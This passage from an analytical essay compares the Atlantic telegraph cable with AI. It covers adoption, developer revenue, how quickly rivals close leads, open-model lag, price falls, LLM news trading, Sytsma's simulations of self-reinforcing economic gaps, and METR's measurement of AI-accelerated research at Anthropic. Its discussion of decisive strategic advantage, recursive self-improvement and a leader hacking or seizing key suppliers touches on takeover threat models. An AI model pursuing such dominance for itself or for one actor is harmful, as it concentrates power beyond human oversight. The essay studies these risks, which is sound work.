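That navy was itself under threat from Germany, which had built a fleet large enough to keep most of Britain's warships in home waters. This is why the dominions and Japan had to take the colonial wireless stations. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, admitted that if the British fleet lost decisively, Britain "could lose the war in an afternoon". Britain's lead in cables had not stopped its main rival from building a fleet that could defeat it at sea, so it did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

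Bostrom allowed that the holder of such an advantage might choose not to use it, and in peacetime Britain did hold back. Its companies sold telegrams to anyone, and London factories sold cable to foreign buyers. A government seeking domination could have stopped these sales, and Germany might then have waited longer than 34 years for its own line to New York. But from August 1914 Britain held nothing back, and it still fell far short of domination.

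It also seems unlikely that cables made Britain powerful. Britain already had the largest navy and a worldwide empire in 1866, and these were among the reasons it came to own the cables. Since Britain was the state that could do most with them, a decisive advantage should have been more likely there than anywhere else. Yet after Britain cut Germany's cables in 1914, it took four more years and the help of several allies to drive the German army out of Belgium and France.

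## How fast AI capability has turned into use, revenue and lasting leads

Germany took 34 years to lay its own telegraph line to New York. When an AI developer has pulled ahead, rivals have usually matched it within months. People have also adopted AI far faster than merchants adopted the cable, but the biggest profits so far have gone to a chip company.

### Fast use and slow profits

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, whereas a telegram to London cost at least £5 in 1867.

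Businesses have been slower. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. That is more than the share of American businesses that use AI, so McKinsey must have surveyed a different mix of companies.

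AI use can grow quickly without raising profits because saved time does not appear in a company's accounts. Suppose a firm has 1,000 office workers who each earn $100,000. If 160 of them use AI daily and it saves each of them half an hour of an eight-hour day, the firm gains time worth $1 million a year. But its profit rises only if it sells more or pays fewer people. If the workers spend the half hour polishing their reports and each subscription costs $300 a year, profit falls by $48,000.

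If the firm takes on more work instead, its competitors can buy the same AI, and if they do the same, the price of the work falls and customers keep the gain. Something like this probably happened to the cotton merchants after 1866, when they shipped more cotton and earned less from it. One would expect McKinsey's flat figure if AI did very little for companies, but also if it did a lot and competition passed the gain on to customers. And because the question is only whether AI had any effect, the figure would stay at 37 per cent even if every company that already had a gain doubled it.

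Companies also need time to reorganize work around AI. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's progress and cost, reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general ranking. A company that has to check everything a model produces can't simply hand over a job. It has to decide who does the checking and what the staff do instead.

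Software firms had less to change because programmers already kept their work in files that a model could read, and many ran automatic tests that caught mistakes. That may be why AI developers have earned so much from programmers so soon. The cotton exchanges were similarly ready for the cable because they already had common grades and newsrooms.

### What the developers earn

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. That is a fifty-fold rise in a little over two and a half years, to roughly a thousandth of the world economy.

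Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was about $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Their combined revenue grew by about 47 per cent in three months, which would be nearly fivefold growth if it lasted a year. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, while OpenAI's picked up.

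Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its share, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks. Still, OpenAI lost its early lead in quarterly revenue to Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT created the mass market.

You and Bye trace the growth to two moments when models became good enough for many people to rely on. GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed until coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, reached a similar threshold in late 2025. GPT-3 resembles the 1858 cable in that the capability existed for a couple of years before a product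 that most customers could use.

It is unclear from this history whether revenue is growing because the models keep improving or because more customers are finding them. Growth from new customers usually slows after a few years as fewer remain to be found, while growth from better models could last as long as the models keep improving. You and Bye expect revenue would keep rising for a while even if progress stopped, but progress hasn't stopped, so nobody has been able to separate the two causes.

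Christiano's revenue test counts every tenfold rise in revenue against a sudden takeoff. By that test, a fifty-fold rise is moderate evidence for his side, but $10 trillion a year, the least he expected before growth explodes, is almost a hundred times the August figure. If revenue tripled every year, it would get there in a little over four years. At the same rate, You and Bye calculate, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years, though they say this is not a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the economy.

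### Two leads and how long they lasted

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. The model reasoned at length before answering, and it did better on mathematics and science the longer it reasoned. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computers could run it without paying DeepSeek.

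But R1 only matched o1, and OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. OpenAI's monopoly on o1's level of reasoning lasted about four months, and OpenAI was still ahead when it ended. Customers care mostly that the monopoly ended, because a cheap equivalent will do if o1 was good enough for them, but the fact that OpenAI was still ahead matters more to anyone worried about a decisive lead.

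The lead was shorter still in April 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps that April since its testing began in 2023. AISI did not rank the two models against each other, so this is evidence that a rival was close behind, but not that it had drawn level.

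Copying can't explain a gap that short. Preparing and training a model of this size takes months, so OpenAI must have been well on the way to GPT-5.5 before it could have learned anything from Mythos Preview. More likely, both companies were buying similar chips and scaling up similar methods. Hanson expected leaks to narrow a leader's advantage, but OpenAI may not have needed a leak.

### How far the free models trail

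Open-weight models, whose weights are public, affect how long a lead lasts because no owner can raise their price or cut a customer off. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, an open model closed the gap with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about 17 months after its release. DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, after about seven months. For R1, the delay was about four months.

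It has not kept shrinking since. Estimates now run from three months to ten, depending on what the researchers tested:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos | About 7 months |
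| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The gap is almost twice as long on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, or on close copies of them, which raises a model's score more than its ability to answer new questions. The estimates of three and four months for general ability may therefore be too short.

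Four months can also be a large gap when models improve quickly. Epoch AI equates its four-month gap with 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 of June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the longer test less because it has fewer tests of that kind, and its simulated networks have no defenders.

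AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open models gained ground on its tests. But it warned that this gain did not predict how soon they would repeat the jumps of April 2026. In mid-October Epoch AI rated the next version, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, or about March or April. So after half a year, an open model had either just reached Mythos Preview's level or not yet reached it.

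The revenue gap is far wider than the capability gap. China's six leading AI firms, including several of the main developers of open models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The two American companies take 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the gap exists because the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves the open ones in "perpetual catch-up". A company can therefore earn a great deal from a lead of a few months if it keeps renewing that lead.

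### Falling prices and who gains from them

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

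The example shows how much the rate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites two earlier studies. In one, the cost of getting a correct answer fell about 3-fold a year on a set of hard competition mathematics problems and about 24-fold on an easier set. In the other, the price of a given level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. The average of 13 is useful for comparison with other technologies but would be a poor guide to the price of any single task.

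These prices are for a fixed level of ability. A firm that kept buying exactly last year's performance would see its bill fall by more than 90 per cent. Developers' revenue has still risen, because customers use the models far more and most move to better ones. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, while heavier use added about $6 billion. By contrast, when the Atlantic cable's owner halved its tariff in 1867, revenue rose by only about an eighth.

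Competition also limits what a developer can charge for older abilities. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. Within about a year, a model of the same ability will run on a consumer chip. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from this that a company would struggle to hold a market with a fixed level of capability.

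The largest profits have gone to the supplier of chips:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (to 25 October) | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |

NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, kept about 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, slightly higher than a year earlier, even though Google and others have been ordering large numbers of chips of their own design.

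OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are measured differently. OpenAI's figure is adjusted to leave out some costs. Anthropic made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue on its own adjusted measure, which omits pay in shares and a charge for matching employees' donations. Its official accounts show a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that is an accounting adjustment related to its financing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

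Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, almost 60% of its revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the company had made an operating profit in only one of the previous seven quarters.

NVIDIA's profits are weak evidence about who captures the value of AI, though, because its customers are buying ahead of their own earnings. Its sales to data centres were $107.6 billion in the quarter, four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Epoch AI expected five big technology companies to be spending more on data centres and equipment than their operations bring in by the third quarter. Much of NVIDIA's profit therefore comes from investors who expect AI to be valuable later. If they are wrong, they will bear the loss, and NVIDIA will already have been paid, as the makers of the failed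 cables of 1857 and 1858 were.

Users who pay little or nothing may have gained the most. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth about $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, on top of what they paid. They asked people how much money they would accept to give it up for a month. OpenAI and Anthropic ended 2024 with combined annualised revenue of $6.5 billion. Even if all of it had come from American consumers, it would be only about 6 per cent of the total of revenue and consumer gains. People are bad at valuing things they have never had to pay for, so the $97 billion could be far off, but it would have to be several times too high for the sellers' share to look large.

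### Trading on news with a language model

The brokers who used the cable in 1866 profited from getting news early. Today everyone in a market can get the news at the same moment, but someone still has to read it and decide what it means for a share price. A language model can read thousands of headlines before the market opens.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not include what happened next. When the insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and announced it would buy back its own shares, a commercial scoring tool rated the headline as good for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance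 of a takeover at a higher price.

A simulated strategy bought shares with good news each day and bet against those with bad news. For overnight news, the model was right about the opening price on 93 per cent of days, and the bets would have earned 3.06 per cent a day. Nobody could have earned that without knowing the news before it was public, because the price had already moved by the time the market opened. A trader who bought and sold between the open and the close could have earned 0.34 per cent a day before costs.

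That is still a huge return before trading costs, but the strategy replaces all of its shares every day. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.2 per cent, a trader pays 0.2 per cent on the shares he buys and another 0.2 per cent on those he bets against, so he spends 0.4 per cent a day to earn 0.34 per cent. Lopez-Lira and Tang think that only traders with very low costs, such as firms whose business is quoting prices, could profit.

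Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, got a better result with an older type of model. Their strategy gained 355 per cent between August 2021 and July 2023 after costs of 0.1 per cent. Tests on past news can overstate a model's skill if it learned during training what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) checks for this with a query that tests only what a model recalls, and the model's answers to that query predicted share returns on their own.

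It is harder to establish whether the profit shrank as more people used language models. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured it with the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by how much the return swings, scaled to a year. Holding a broad range of shares has typically given a ratio of about 0.5. Their strategy's ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Taken at face value, these figures mean the advantage halved about once a year.

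They call the link to wider use of AI "suggestive", and even that may be too strong. The drop from 6.54 to 3.68, more than half of the total fall, came before ChatGPT had been out for more than a month. The ratios are also imprecise. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, which is 2 for a single quarter and about 1.5 for five months. The fall from 2022 to 2024 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

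*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, November 2026) reported a stricter test. The team fixed its hypotheses and methods in advance, then tried them once on news from January to July 2026 about S&P 500 companies, with names, dates and price movements removed. Across companies, the forecasts of three commercial models had a correlation of about 0.075 with price moves between the previous close and the open, and about zero with moves after the open. A model that the team trained itself reached 0.065 on data from late 2025 but only 0.020 in the final test. None of the planned strategies made money after costs and a correction for the number of variants tried.

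Hiding the companies' names did not work very well. When the commercial models were asked to pick the company from four in the same industry, they were right 62 to 74 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for the baseline. All the models were released after the test period, so they might have known what had happened to the companies. That knowledge should have helped them, which makes their failure after the open more convincing.

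Dehkordi and colleagues work independently or at small trading and AI firms, and a negative result doesn't obviously help such firms promote themselves. But their test doesn't prove that the profits Lopez-Lira and Tang found have disappeared. Those profits came largely from small companies and bad news, where fewer traders are watching and betting against a share is expensive. Dehkordi and colleagues tested the S&P 500, which contains only large companies, whose prices may already have reflected the news by the market open in 2022. Repeating the 2026 test on small companies would give much better evidence of whether wider use removed the profits.

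### The cable and AI compared

The last column gives a judgement on whether the two figures measure the same kind of thing.

| | Atlantic cable | AI | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effect on customers | Cotton prices within weeks, wheat after about 9 years | Share of firms reporting a profit effect flat at 37% | No: market prices against company accounts |
| First match by a rival | 3 years (1866 to 1869) | About 4 months for o1, under a month for a close rival to Mythos Preview | Yes |
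| Fall in price | 20-fold in 23 years | About 13-fold a year | Roughly: AI's price is for a fixed test score |
| Seller's early earnings | About 33% a year on capital | Losses at both leading developers | Partly |
| Seller's share of the gain | At most 9–27% of the gain from cotton | About 6% of the gain to American consumers in 2024 | Weakly: prices against survey answers |
| Traders' advantage from news | Lag of ten days between markets fell to about zero | Return after the open small in 2021–24, about zero for large companies in 2026 | Partly: faster delivery against better reading |

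The rows on rivals and prices are the most useful, and AI moved much faster in both. A second cable company had to raise money, order thousands of miles of cable and find a ship that could lay it, while DeepSeek could rent or buy existing computers. The cable's tariff took until the mid-1880s to fall 13-fold.

The sellers' earnings are harder to compare because the cable company had done most of its spending by the time the line opened. Its customers in 1868 were content with the cable of 1866. Anthropic's customers can move to a better model within days, so the company has to pay for the next model while it sells the current one. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

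## When a lead grows instead of shrinking

The owner of the first lasting Atlantic cable had a competitor after three years, and leading AI developers have usually had one within months. In both cases rivals closed the gap faster than the leader could widen it. But a lead can also grow if better technology helps its owner improve it further. Davidson's growth formula assumes this kind of feedback, and Tobias Sytsma of RAND tried to work out what would produce it.

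### Two gaps that feed each other

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models a world where AI can do any job a person can, with a leader and a follower that could be countries or blocs. He tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does) and hardware (the chips, data centres and power to run it).

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology level to the follower's. If the leader's technology is twice as good, the gap is about 0.69. Doubling that gap squares the ratio, making the leader's technology four times as good, while halving it takes the square root of the ratio, making the leader's technology about 1.4 times as good.

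Once any initial head start has worn off, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the race:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The two λs describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λx means the technology gap shrinks as rivals copy and catch up. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

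Suppose both λs are negative and the technology gap is G. The deployment gap then tends towards ρG / |λz|, where the gain from better technology equals the loss from fading. Learning from a deployment gap of that size adds βρG / |λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|G a year. The lead therefore grows if βρ is greater than λxλz.

For a technology like the cable, β is close to zero, because carrying more telegrams did little to improve the next cable. British engineers learned about signal delay from running long lines, but foreigners could hire them and buy London-made cable. If β is zero and λx is −0.25, the technology gap halves in about 2.8 years, whatever ρ is. Better technology may still widen the deployment gap for a while, but that gap also fades once the technology gap is gone.

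Now let β and ρ both be 0.9 and both λs be −0.2. If the two gaps are equal, each loses 20 per cent of its size a year and gains 90 per cent from the other, so both grow at a continuous rate of 70 per cent a year and double in about one year. The table shows how many times as good the leader's technology is, for a leader that starts 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment.

| Years | Cable-like technology | Strong feedback |
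|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 23 |

In the strong-feedback case, the technology gap grows because use improves the technology and the better technology attracts more use. AI does not improve itself directly in this case, and without the feedback from use, the gap would fade nearly as fast as the cable's.

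The last column also assumes unlimited hardware. Sytsma's "development flywheel" uses the same values but includes a hardware limit. A leader that runs out of chips can't deploy more AI just because its AI is better. It has to earn more and spend some of the income on hardware, and the hardware gap fades as well. With his values for those steps, the lead grows at about 15 per cent a year instead of 70 and takes four and a half years to double, which gives a rival time to notice and respond.

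### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

The gaps eventually closed in about 20 per cent of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. In the remaining runs the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher. Longer head starts made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

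Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-improving AI, which in this model means a λx above zero. In nearly all the others, the leader reached that gap by spending its extra income on hardware.

It would be a mistake to read these shares as the chances of each outcome in the real world. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is above zero. Whenever λx is above zero, the ranges he chose for the other values guarantee that the lead grows. More than 60 per cent of the runs were therefore going to diverge by assumption. His counts of hundredfold gaps allow a rough split:

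| | Runs (approximate) | Reached a hundredfold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology lead feeds on itself (λx above 0) | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Technology lead fades if left alone (λx below 0) | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

About half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap, including 78 per cent of those in which the technology lead fed on itself and 5 per cent of the others. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that a lead feeds on itself would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent (a fifth of 78 plus four-fifths of 5).

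The top of the range for λx rests on several assumptions. Recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of the extra progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying, which gives about 0.5. That quarter is a guess about how well a leader can keep its advantage to itself, which is the very point people disagree about. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research.

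Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, and he presents the runs as a study of how such a race could behave, not as a forecast. He also keeps every coefficient fixed for 20 years. He notes that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, the lead would level off at some very large size instead of growing without limit. The model leaves out new alliances and other political responses.

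He also simulated what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One package of measures restricted the leader's access to advanced chips, its supply chains and its ability to turn income into more hardware. At medium strength it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the runs where AI did not improve itself, but in only 6 per cent where it did. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped more than acting forcefully afterwards. Even so, the strongest version prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-improving AI.

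### Whether copying speeds up with invention

If AI speeds up invention, how far ahead the leader stays depends on how much copying speeds up too. Suppose a company needs a year to develop a new generation of robot, and a rival needs six months to take one apart and copy it. The rival stays half a generation behind. If invention becomes 100 times faster, a new generation appears about every four days, and a rival that still needs six months to copy one is 50 generations behind. If its copying becomes ten times faster, it is five generations behind. If its copying also becomes 100 times faster, it is half a generation behind again.

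Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research. He noted that spies and entrepreneurs had smuggled out blueprints and expertise from Britain despite laws meant to keep its early industrial technology at home. But he thought much more leaks from an entire economy than from a single AI project.

He made the argument again in response to Davidson's 2025 essay, and added that secrets might become easier to keep. Once AI systems do the research, few people will know anything worth stealing, and a foreign government can't plant a spy among programs in a data centre. Davidson replied that anyone copying a product has clues that its inventor didn't have, so if AI speeds up invention 100-fold, it should speed up copying at least as much. He also thought spies accounted for only a small part of the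 spread of technology, which also spreads through what companies publish and sell. In his Forethought essay, he pointed out that rivals can train their own models on the output of any model they can rent.

Kokotajlo had pictured human engineers trying to copy machines designed by a superhuman AI, while Davidson had pictured a rival with strong AI of its own. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had an equally good AI workforce, copying might also speed up almost 100-fold.

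In the case in between, the rival's AI is six months older. Kokotajlo expected such a rival to copy faster than people do now, but much less than 100 times faster. He used *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped write, as a rough guide. When the leader's software research in that scenario runs at 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson worked out that six months at that pace might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He conceded that Germany might well be too slow to catch up if it had to rely on the older AI.

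Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen after the burst of software progress. Davidson thought progress would have to slow down, and that rivals would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years, rivals would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the building to overlap with the software burst, so that the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful factories and equipment by the time anyone matched its AI. Davidson agreed that this would be enough to outgrow everyone else, but he doubted that factories could double in number every three months or less so soon after the burst.

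Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much leverage existing companies would have. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson answered that ASML keeps some of its knowledge in employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection, and that rebuilding its factories would take months even with much better AI.

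The evidence so far fits Davidson's picture better, because the leaders' closest rivals have strong AI of their own and have caught up within months. But nobody has yet seen invention run at close to 100 times its normal speed, so we can't tell from this evidence whether six months would be too long to wait in such a period.

### What a fixed delay costs

Even if copying keeps pace with invention, a follower that stays two years behind loses more when growth is faster. If both economies grow at an annual rate g and the follower is D years behind, the leader's output is (1 + g)^D times the follower's. At 3 per cent growth, a two-year delay puts the leader 6 per cent ahead. At 30 per cent growth, it puts the leader 69 per cent ahead, and the follower produces 41 per cent less than it would without the delay.

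An essay on the economics blog ChatGDP compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch. Riders a few seconds apart spread out along the road as they speed up, even though the time between them stays the same.

It gives practical reasons why poor countries would adopt AI late even if they could buy it on the day it came out. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to run, an employer in Seattle who replaces a worker costing $65,000 saves $15,000. An employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, whose worker costs $2,000 a year, would lose $48,000. As robots get cheaper, automation eventually pays in Lilongwe too. If robots cost ten times as much relative to workers in one country as in another, and their cost halves every three years, the first country will automate about ten years later, since it takes a little over three halvings to cut the cost to a tenth.

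In the essay's central scenario, rich economies automate over 15 years, reach 18 per cent growth and stay ten years ahead of poor ones. Average incomes in the developing world end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. The scenario assumes that robots will learn to do most physical work. If AI could automate only office jobs, poorer countries could specialise in physical work and the delay would matter much less.

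A fixed delay does not reinforce itself the way Sytsma's gaps can. If the leader's growth fell back to 3 per cent, then two years later a follower two years behind would again be only 6 per cent poorer. But followers don't always complete the leader's path. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

### AI that does AI research

Three features of the cable kept its owner's lead from growing. Using it did not speed up work on better cables, anyone with the money could buy access to it, and it improved only one of the many things that trade depends on. AI may differ in all three respects.

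AI developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for their next models. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but that the company had not yet reached recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, doubted that it would happen in 2026. In *Import AI 455* (2026), he thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, most likely in a small demonstration first.

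The most careful measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

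Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models might have been scored too low, which would exaggerate later growth, or that Anthropic might tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

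METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8 and everything else 0.2. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

AI therefore speeds up AI research, at least at one company. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a lead also depends on how fast rivals are moving. If a developer that is four months ahead doubles its pace and its nearest rival does not, then after a year the developer has done 24 months of work at the old pace and the rival has done 12, so the lead has grown from 4 months of work to 16. If the rival doubles its pace too, the lead is still 4 months of work at the old pace, but the rival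 can now do that work in two months.

Anthropic's closest rival appears to have a similar loop. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has said that it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement in its systems. A chart discussed by the programmer Willison (2026) shows OpenAI's daily AI spending per researcher rising from about $150 in June 2026 to $600 in late August. This increase does not prove that research sped up, but a company would be unlikely to quadruple its spending in two months without getting some benefit.

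It is also unclear whether the pace will keep rising. Zinner (*Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, 2026) notes that Anthropic's technical reports had pointed to a one-time jump from a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) stresses that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising.

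The two possibilities are hard to tell apart at first. If the pace stays at twice its old level, the coming year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace keeps doubling every year, the coming year will bring about 2.9 years' worth and the year after that about 5.8. METR's interval for the past year was 1.5 to 2.8, so a similarly rough measurement could easily miss the difference in the first year.

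### Models and methods that are not for sale

A telegraph cable earned money only by carrying other people's messages, and the Anglo-American company had no private cable faster than the one its customers used. An AI developer can use its best model for its own research before anyone else gets it, and METR's data included the performance of models Anthropic had not released.

Willison guessed that OpenAI's spending rose steeply from late July because its staff had got access to GPT-6 Astra, which was on the market by the time he wrote in early September. If he is right, the staff had it for at most about six weeks before the public did. If the unreleased model made researchers 20 per cent more productive than the best public one (an invented figure), six weeks of private use would add a little over a week to the company's lead. The gain would be much larger if the company held the model back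 for a year, or if each new model made a much bigger difference than the last.

A lab that holds a model back also loses revenue that would pay for the next one. But selling access to the best models helps to shorten the seller's lead, because rivals can train on a model's answers and use it to write their own code. Telegraph customers got no such help, since a Liverpool merchant learned nothing about laying cables from a telegram. Willison proposed going further by letting everyone use the top-ranked model for AI research except the lab that made it, which would give the labs behind better tools than the leader.

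Developers can also keep their methods secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's assessment, explaining that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a modest example of the hoarding of ideas that Kokotajlo described in 2019.

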